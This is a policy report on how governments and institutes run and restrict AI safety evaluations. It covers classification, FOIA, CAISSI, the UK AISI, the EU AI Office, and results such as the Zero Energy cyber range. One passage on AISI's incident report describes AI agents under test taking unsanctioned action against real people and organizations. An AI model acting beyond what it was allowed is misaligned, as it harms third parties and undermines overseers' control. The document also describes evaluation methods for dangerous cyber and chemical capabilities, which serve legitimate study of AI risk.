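# Where to house AI safety evaluations whose results must stay restricted

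## Why are some AI safety results kept secret, and who decides?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, run these tests before and after release, as do governments, universities and nonprofit groups. Much of what they learn can be published, but some cannot, because a detailed account of how well a model helps with a chemical weapon may help someone build one. A restricted result is a finding withheld from the public in whole or in part, whether by government classification, by contract or by the evaluator's own choice.

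Somebody has to run these tests, hold the results and vouch for them to people who cannot read them. Who does this affects whether the results are right, whether outsiders believe them and whether funders can distort them. The choice became pressing in the United States in 2026, when much frontier-model testing became classified, notably after President Trump's June executive order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*).

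### What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it. These evaluations usually cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A harmless example illustrates the method just as well, so suppose the feared act is opening a toy safe.

The evaluators write fifty tasks, such as recognizing the lock from a photograph, putting the steps in order, and working out why an attempt failed. The developer lends them a version of the model with reduced safeguards, because the ordinary version might refuse every task, and refusals would reveal little about its ability. (METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calls image generators of this sort "helpful-only" in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.) The model attempts each task while software keeps a transcript.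 A locksmith then grades the transcripts against an answer key and finds 31 of the 50 correct, a score of 62%.

The evaluators may also want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. To do this, they give toy safes to beginners and let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine. If 40% of the beginners with the model open the safe and 15% of the others do, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The evaluators might then report that the model gives beginners real help, mostly in diagnosing failed attempts, and that the developer should improve its filters before release.

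Real tests cover more serious subjects, such as the risk from AI models in chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) meant to help government agencies judge that risk. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from Scale's work with CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It was previously called the US AI Safety Institute, and then CAISI.

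An evaluator could publish or withhold each of five things separately: the items (the tasks and their answer key), the transcripts, the score, the method, and the fact that a test took place.

### Four reasons for withholding, and what each one covers

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that results could help an attacker, and it applies most strongly to the transcripts. Thirty-one of the toy-safe transcripts are worked solutions, which in a real evaluation would be instructions for an attacker. The written finding can carry the same risk in half a line, since an attacker who learns that the model is best at diagnosing failures knows what to use it for. The score is much less dangerous, because a score of 62 doesn't teach anyone to open a safe. Still, a high score might show a thief which model is worth stealing, and METR concedes that silence about a model's existence or abilities gives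 some security through obscurity. METR compares the case to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately. The comparison works well for cyberattacks, where a patch removes most of the need for secrecy, but badly for weapons, where there is nothing to patch.

Publishing test items can also make a test unreliable. Developers train models on text gathered from the web, and if the fifty tasks and their answers end up there, a later model may have seen them. It would then score well from memory, and the evaluators would mistake recall for skill. To prevent this, evaluators can keep the items private, along with any transcript that quotes them. This is no reason to withhold the score or a description of the test's design, and the evaluators can release the items once they retire the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards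 agency, announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models using what *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) calls exclusive data.

Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can be a trade secret in American law if the firm treats it as secret and the secrecy has commercial value. A test method can qualify, and so can the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability. Before a product launch, the developer's claim may therefore cover the test score and even the test's existence. In Hattingh's hypothetical example, a developer could lawfully black out the whole description of a new, efficient testing procedure because a rival could copy it from its basic premise alone.

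Of the four reasons, trade secrecy deserves the most suspicion, because the developer claiming it has other motives for silence. A bad safety result is embarrassing whether or not a competitor could use it. Hattingh found only weak checks on what a developer might redact under four state transparency bills, from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. Firms have an incentive to treat a doubtful trade secret as a real one until a court rules otherwise.

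The remaining reason is that a test may draw on classified knowledge, meaning that the government has formally ruled that disclosing it would damage national security. The few officials who know the secret can write better tasks than outsiders, and only they can grade the answers with confidence. But if a model pieces together an answer from public sources and one of these officials marks it correct, the mark confirms the secret. This is a reason to restrict the test questions, the answer key and the graded transcripts. It is often a reason to restrict the score as well, since a score of 62% on questions about a secret indicates how much of it is already public. If the government does not want to admit its interest in the subject, the existence of the test must also stay secret.

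A single evaluation report can easily contain all four kinds of material, so it makes sense to classify each part separately. Otherwise, a harmless score may be kept secret just because it appears in the same report as a dangerous transcript.

### Classification and clearances

The US government's strongest tool is classification under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. ISOO (2026) confirmed in a March notice that the order is still in force.

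Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials designated by the President, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing may make the initial decision to classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. "Confidential" is for information whose release could reasonably cause damage, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control, so a developer's private test of its own model falls outside these rules if the government neither commissioned the work nor controls the result. Finally, the information must fall into one of eight categories, three of which closely fit AI evaluations: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or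 capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.

Several lesser provisions matter to evaluators. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the standard for classification, so a test made of fifty questions from open textbooks could in principle be classified. Anyone who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document and needs no special authority to do so, so the staff who write a report may do most of the marking. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

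Other provisions limit secrecy. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. They may not use classification to hide error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. When only a small part of a document is secret, they must put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Evaluation reports need this kind of part-by-part sorting. However, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

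To read classified results, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. Even an expert with a Top Secret clearance has no right to see the results if the job does not require it. The most sensitive intelligence information must also be kept to an approved secure room or building, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). ISOO reminded agency staff that they may not enter classified information into an AI system that connects to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such material. An official therefore cannot type a classified question into a developer's public chatbot, so either the model has to be brought into a secure environment or the developer has to build one.

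Declassification is mostly up to those who classified the information. The official who made the decision may reverse it, as may a successor, a supervisor with the same authority or someone with a written delegation. Each classification decision also sets a date or event when classification ends. The default is ten years and the limit is normally 25, with exceptions that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. People who lawfully hold the information may challenge its status, members of the public may request a review, and both may appeal to an interagency panel. ISOO's director may require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the President.

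The President has final authority over all of this. In July 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Trump had given the acting intelligence director that freedom, and quoted a former official who feared it could expose cyber exploits and endanger lives. Evaluators who use classification to protect a dangerous transcript therefore depend on the judgment of whoever can declassify it.

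Nuclear weapons information is secret by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies it as Restricted Data without any official having to decide. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Act among federal controls on privately generated scientific information, so it can apply to private tests that the executive order does not cover. If a developer asks its own model about warhead design, the transcript could be Restricted Data even with no government involvement. The Energy Department decides what to release from the category, jointly with the Defense Department where the information mainly concerns military use, and the executive order's time limits do not apply.

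### Controlled information, contracts and the Freedom of Information Act

Much sensitive government information is not classified. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. The governing rule is *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. It covers information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. A company's internal test report may therefore become CUI once an agency receives a copy.

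Many more people may apply the CUI label than may classify information, including authorized contractors, but they need a legal basis for applying it and cannot invent their own controls. In September 2026, ISOO (2026) instructed agencies to attach an end date or event to all CUI and to give contractors guidance on identifying it in their own work and on challenging the label. The agency that designated the information lifts the control. According to the National Archives' *CUI Registry*, removing the control does not authorize publication, so an evaluation score can lose its marking and remain unpublished.

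Nondisclosure agreements are contracts, and what they cover depends on their wording. Everyone with access to classified information signs one with the government. An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased model may also have to sign one with the developer, covering any of the five parts of the evaluation. The party that was promised secrecy can waive it. Government agreements may also require the signer to submit manuscripts for review before publication, and the executive order's procedure for challenging classification does not apply to documents under that review.

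By contrast, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The agency decides first, and a requester who disagrees can go to court. A CUI marking alone does not justify withholding a record, because agencies must apply FOIA's own criteria (eCFR). An agency may also classify a record after someone has requested it, which can allow the agency to withhold it, but a senior official must take part and the agency must proceed document by document.

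A lawsuit over the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release shows the exemptions at work. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies and White House offices on September 1, 2026, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. An early batch of 132 pages arrived almost entirely redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found. On October 30 the government withheld a further 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the grounds:

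| Records withheld | Exemptions the government cited |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model, 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

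The government claims both national security and commercial confidentiality for the same 28 messages, because it derived the list of partners from companies' customer lists. A requester who defeated one claim would still face the others. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement between the parties in September. Most requesters never sue. The backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* calls the law broken.

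### The 1985 rule for federally funded research

Since 1985, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189, has limited how far the government may restrict science it funds. The Reagan administration issued it because it worried that the Soviet bloc was harvesting American research. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that technology was leaking, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this. The directive therefore leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the mechanism is classification. Agencies are to decide whether to classify the research before they award the money, and to review their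 awards periodically. They may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memo, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

For AI evaluations, the directive seems to rule out an agency funding a university's tests, leaving them unclassified and asking the researchers to keep the results to themselves. But it covers only fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for the university's own staff, defines it the same way. A team that accepts limits on publication in order to get access to an unreleased model has probably stepped outside that definition. The directive therefore protects open work on testing methods better than it protects a confidential test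 of a particular company's product.

### Four places to put the work

A government AI safety institute, such as CAISSI, is a public body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A classified government process restricts the tests, the criteria or both to cleared officials, sometimes through a classified annex. This is a secret attachment to a public law, order or report, and it may contain that document's operative details. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is run by a contractor under a long-term relationship with a government agency, called its sponsor. The sponsor funds the center, sets its mission, reviews its performance and gives it special access to government data. The national laboratories are the Energy Department's research sites.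 Most are legally FFRDCs, and a few design the country's nuclear weapons and so work with Restricted Data every day.

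## How do government AI safety institutes handle results they cannot publish?

Government AI safety institutes normally publish their work. The US institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which usually publishes standards, and its British counterpart posts test results on its website. Both also hold results they cannot publish, either because a developer shared the model in confidence or because the grading drew on classified knowledge.

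### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISSI cannot order a company to hand over a model. It tests unreleased American models because their developers lend them under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had ties to the center since the Biden administration founded it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (Documents from before the renaming carry the center's former name, CAISI.)

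The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers frequently supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government convened by CAISI. Even if the findings are never published, the developer can use them to improve its product, and officials learn what American models can do and how they compare with foreign ones.

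The taskforce gives a standards agency access to people who know weapons secrets and can grade answers that touch on them. Because their grades may be classified, CAISI may be unable to publish a result even if the developer has no objection. The May agreements allow for this by supporting tests in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will be tested in such environments, but NIST said only that they could be. It did not explain who decides whether a result becomes public.

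The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and called CAISSI the "right institutional home" for evaluation, citing its expertise and its voluntary approach. But because the approach is voluntary, developers can stop providing models if they dislike how CAISSI handles their results. This gives CAISSI a reason to keep a company's information confidential even where no law requires it.

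### How many evaluations CAISSI has published

In the May announcement, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including tests of advanced models that were still unreleased. The number of published reports is far smaller.

By then the center had published evaluations of models from two Chinese companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November the center tested a Moonshot AI model, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

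CAISI tested American models earlier, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST lists joint pre-deployment testing with the British institute from that period, and in late 2024 the two institutes published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

That makes about five published evaluations, compared with more than 40 completed. The published share of those 40 may be even smaller, because NIST gave the figure while describing its agreements with developers and may not have counted the evaluations of Chinese models, which needed no agreement. But there may also be more published evaluations, since NIST's list omits the one of Kimi K2 Thinking and may omit others.

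### The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the President's new executive order. Gizmodo names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISSI was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. The executive order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capability. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

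This account comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and the private groups that build benchmarks. He added that CAISSI's public work had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had alerted businesses to security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd accepted that the NSA had a role, and asked officials to let CAISSI work alongside it and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

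Other members of Congress asked in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, according to ABC News. At least three assessments appeared after the instruction, so ABC News was overstating the change by November, when it described the center as having stopped publishing its research altogether.

| Model assessed | Developer | Date | Relative to the June instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Published September 30, 2025 | Before |
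| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Tested November 2025 | Before |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Published May 1, 2026 | Before |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Published July 17, 2026 | After |
| Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK) | Moonshot AI | Published July 23, 2026 | After |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Published after August 14, 2026 | After |

Every developer in the table is Chinese. No further assessment devoted to an American model has appeared since the pause. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the instruction as covering reports on "leading AI models", so it may not have applied to the Chinese models, which were behind the leaders. Officials may also have made an exception for foreign models, or relaxed the pause after Budd's letter. No public evidence establishes the reason.

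Fear of helping attackers only partly explains which results institutes withhold. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks in developing a software attack, which could help an attacker choose a model. The best argument for publishing this finding is that it warns companies considering the model and gives attackers little, because GLM-5.2 is open-weight and anyone can download it and strip out its refusals. CAISI also had no lending agreement with Z.ai to protect, because it had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers.

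Those are sound reasons for treating open-weight models differently, but they do not justify the center staying silent about an American model that the public has been using for months. A government that publishes critical reports on foreign products but withholds those on domestic ones gives domestic firms an advantage, whatever its motive.

### What the GLM-5.2 assessment discloses and withholds

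The 21-page assessment is a good example of separating the publishable parts of an evaluation from the rest. It contains scores with margins of error, the settings the model ran under, and a description of each benchmark, but the center keeps the items private for at least four tests.

In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On PortBench they scored 41.7 and 60.7, a gap of 19 points instead of 12. The wider gap would be expected if GLM-5.2's training data had included the public problems or close variants of them, but PortBench may also just be harder. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the test items, which are withheld to keep them out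 of training data.

The center is more guarded about biology. It describes its private biology test in two sentences, as a set of sensitive questions. It scores whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A detailed wrong answer therefore scores as well as a detailed right one, which limits how well the score measures danger. This is a sensible trade because confirming that a particular answer is correct is itself a risk in biology, and a published score cannot do that.

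The assessment includes American models as a baseline. The center tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards off, and published the scores. On ExploitBench, a public test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Five weeks after the reported instruction, the government thus published, on NIST's public website, a cyberattack score for a version of the model whose misuse officials had feared (NIST, 2026).

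NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the British, followed six days later and disclosed less. Its text pools the results for American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Pooling lets readers see how far the Chinese model trails the American ones without learning which American model is the most dangerous, but it also prevents them from holding any one American developer to account.

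### Methods work that still appears

CAISSI has continued to publish on how to test models. On November 24, 2026, it invited comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a comment deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.) NIST also lists a recent document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Such work is easier to release because a general method for running a trial with beginners doesn't expose any company's model or give attackers instructions.

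The center is also looking for ways to work around secrecy. In March 2026, NIST announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets people analyze data they cannot see. The aim is an evaluation that satisfies scientists while protecting both the developer's model and the data owner's test material.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, falls between a method and a result. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, the company contributed test-building capacity, and the government contributed risk expertise and chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop, experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, which cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Unlike older tests that use openly harmful requests, DualChem focuses on realistic questions whose answers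 could be used for good or harm.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often recognized that a question had a possible harmful use and answered anyway. Their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit, although the researchers had expected it to. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train on it.

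DualChem shows that some results can be published even when the subject is dangerous. But an agency or a customer cannot tell from averages across 30 models which model to worry about, and Scale's government collaborator has not published a ranking. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that analyzing the results and making policy from them was the government's job. Under the June instruction, the government may do that analysis only for its own use.

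Money limits publication too. CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. Before a restricted result can be released, staff have to spend time separating the score from the transcripts, consulting the developer and persuading other agencies to clear each part. A small team that has to choose between clearing the last report and testing the next model will probably test the model and leave the report unpublished.

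### The UK AI Security Institute

British ministers created the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They did so without an act of Parliament, so the institute had no legal power to demand models from developers and no independent right to publish its findings. A minister could have silenced it as easily as American officials silenced CAISI.

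Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI's records because they belong to a ministry, but it gives an absolute exemption to information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which works with AISI to design cyber tests, is part of GCHQ, so a requester has little chance of obtaining what the NCSC contributes.

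AISI publishes much more about American models than CAISI does. It names the models, reports how often they succeeded, and explains the limits of the test. But it withholds some details. In May 2024 it published chemistry and biology scores for five models identified only by color, so readers could judge the general state of the technology without learning which model was most capable. It also tends to publish after a developer has launched a model, even when it tested the model beforehand.

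AISI has been unusually open about its own mistakes. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI admitted that it had left internet access open and lacked monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and it announced plans for an outside review by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It told GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing, and its public account names neither the software project nor the individuals affected. AISI also described a flaw in its own cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, but only after fixing it. Software flaws are customarily disclosed this way, with the people at risk warned and what can be repaired fixed before anything is published.

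### The Zero Energy report

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test to date, which used a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must break into and move through on its own. AISI had built earlier ranges with a deliberate weakness for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that this one had stronger security and no planted route. It imitated the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) cites the accompanying technical report as showing that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

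OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, with the cyber safeguards off, and published the results about two weeks after the launch.

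The institute also disclosed a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

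AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. If the models started with a foothold, the test provides strong evidence that they can move through a network and complete an attack, but weaker evidence that they can get into the network in the first place.

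The error affects the comparison between models much less. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the conclusion that OpenAI's models improved sharply within a few months holds.

The test had other disclosed limits. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test could not measure whether the models would escape detection. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Thesis9 reports that AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves one range may be capable of more than that range demanded.

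Because AISI published the median time along with the fastest, readers could also correct the press. Headlines gave the time as about five hours, which was the fastest of the 12 runs. A typical run took three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, which is a different task from completing it.

If AISI had said only that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated its hardest test, the statement would have been true, but most readers would have concluded too much from it. When evaluators reduce a restricted report to a public summary, they first cut details like the setup error because these look technical and embarrass the evaluator, even though the error contains nothing an attacker could use.

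### The EU AI Office

The European Union imposes legal duties, while the American and British institutes rely on developers' consent. Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and supply it on request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a code of practice that commits them to send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model.

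Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, the purpose of inspections and audits, and public and national security. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the harm a thief could do, but it could also destroy the evidence a later reviewer would need to check whether the AI Office had judged a model correctly.

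Developers have a legal duty to the AI Office, so they cannot end the relationship to avoid an unwelcome question, as they could with CAISSI. But much of what the office receives is the developer's own account of its tests. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, or to appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. The same confidentiality rule covers what the experts learn.

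The public sees little of this material. Under the code of practice, developers should publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to assess or reduce risk, but they may remove sensitive details. Citizens may also request documents from the Commission, which can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. This public-interest test is an advantage when a developer calls a safety result a trade secret, because the American exemption for confidential business information has no such test.

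### Sharing restricted results between countries

Government institutes readily share testing methods and software across borders. CAISI founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science in November 2024, and its ten members include the UK and the EU. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a shared list of good testing practices and unsolved problems. CAISI also used Inspect, the British institute's free testing program, to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, as it explains in an appendix.

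In their work on Kimi K3, the two institutes went further and released joint findings about a particular model. This was an easy case because the developer was Chinese and planned to let anyone download the model within days. Sharing a restricted result about an unreleased American model is harder.

The most common obstacle to sharing results with other governments is the contract with the developer. If OpenAI lends the British institute a model on condition that it not share the transcripts, the institute needs OpenAI's permission before sending them to the US government or the EU. OpenAI may have good reason to refuse, because each additional copy could be stolen. It may also prefer that governments not compare their results.

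Classification adds a second layer of restrictions. Before one government gives another a secret document, the two normally need a security agreement, and the people who read it need clearances that both sides accept. The receiving government is then not free to release the document. Under the American executive order on classification, officials may classify information that foreign governments supply in confidence, and the order presumes that its unauthorized disclosure would damage national security. CAISSI could find a confidential transcript from AISI harder to publish than one of its own, even if the subject were otherwise harmless.

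Nuclear weapons information is even more restricted. The Atomic Energy Act permits the United States to share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement, which Britain has had since 1958. Most members of the international network have no comparable agreement, so they could not receive graded transcripts from a test of an AI model on nuclear weapons, even if both institutes wanted to share them.

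Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with a non-EU regulator where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it that guarantees adequate protection. The AI Office therefore cannot give CAISI a developer's report merely because both belong to the same network.

These barriers make governments repeat one another's work. They can also leave disagreements unresolved, because two institutes that reach different conclusions about the same model may be unable to compare the transcripts that would show why. A country with no institute of its own may see only the published part of a result. Every government in the network could read the Zero Energy report on the day AISI posted it, without needing an agreement or clearance.

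### Would a larger American center solve these problems?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has promoted a plan for a much larger center within the Commerce Department, with the working name "CAISI+". Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that the center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The annual cost is about 7 to 15 times CAISI's present allocation, and the range includes what the UK appears to spend.

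Much of the setup money would go toward secure computing. The plan proposes a modest cluster of computers protected to SL-5, a security standard intended to stop the most capable state attackers. Developers might then lend the center a complete model to run on its own machines, which would make the tests less dependent on the developers' systems. For work involving the most sensitive intelligence, which Commerce cannot originate, the center would have formal access to secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense Departments. Until that access is in place, it would use NIST's existing ties with the Energy Department's laboratories.

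The plan addresses the center's capacity weaknesses well. It would pay for specialists, protect borrowed models better and give the center a regular way to take part in classified work. But the center would still depend on other departments' secure facilities, and those departments could put their own projects first. Access to models would remain voluntary at first. IAPS wants the center to base emergency access procedures on its current agreements, and asks the executive branch to study whether the government needs new powers.

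None of the recommendations IAPS lists would give the center a right to publish or require officials to justify blocking publication. The same officials could have given the June instruction to a center with 15 times the budget, because the instruction did not depend on a shortage of money or secure computers. A richer center would complete more evaluations, but under the same instruction it would also withhold more.

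IAPS recommends exempting the center from the Freedom of Information Act for sensitive commercial information, which would reduce openness further. Developers might share more if they knew that no court could release what they shared. But the act already exempts confidential commercial information, and the administration cited that exemption when it withheld messages to AI companies in the Protect Democracy case. A broader exemption would mainly help companies whose claims to secrecy are too weak to succeed under current law, and outsiders have the most reason to want a court to review those claims.

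Congress could improve the plan at little cost by making the center's funding conditional on a publication rule. The center would have to release each evaluation's score, method and known flaws within a fixed time after the model's launch, unless a named official gave written reasons for withholding a particular part. Transcripts and test items would stay protected. The rule would not prevent every improper use of secrecy, but it would create a record of who withheld information and why.

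## What changes when the tests and criteria are classified?

A government can keep part of its AI policy secret in two ways. It can publish a law or order but put some of the details in a classified annex, or it can publish its instructions in full and classify the work officials do to carry them out. The United States has done both. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on classified work and has no publicly known annex.

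### How a classified annex works

Congress's intelligence authorization acts all depend on a secret document. The public text of each act lists the agencies Congress is funding, such as the CIA and the NSA. A short section headed "Classified Schedule of Authorizations" sets their funding at the amounts in a schedule that accompanies the act. Readers learn that the schedule exists and what it is for, but not how much an agency may spend or on which programs.

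The schedule is binding because the act incorporates it by reference, and the Senate intelligence committee's reports describe it as having the legal status of public law. The committees also write a longer classified annex, which explains the figures and contains instructions for the agencies. These instructions are law only if the act incorporates them too, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees will write the next act.

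The schedule goes to the appropriations committees of both chambers and to the President, who distributes the relevant parts to agencies. Other members of Congress may read the annex under their chamber's security rules. With narrow exceptions, the President may not make the schedule public.

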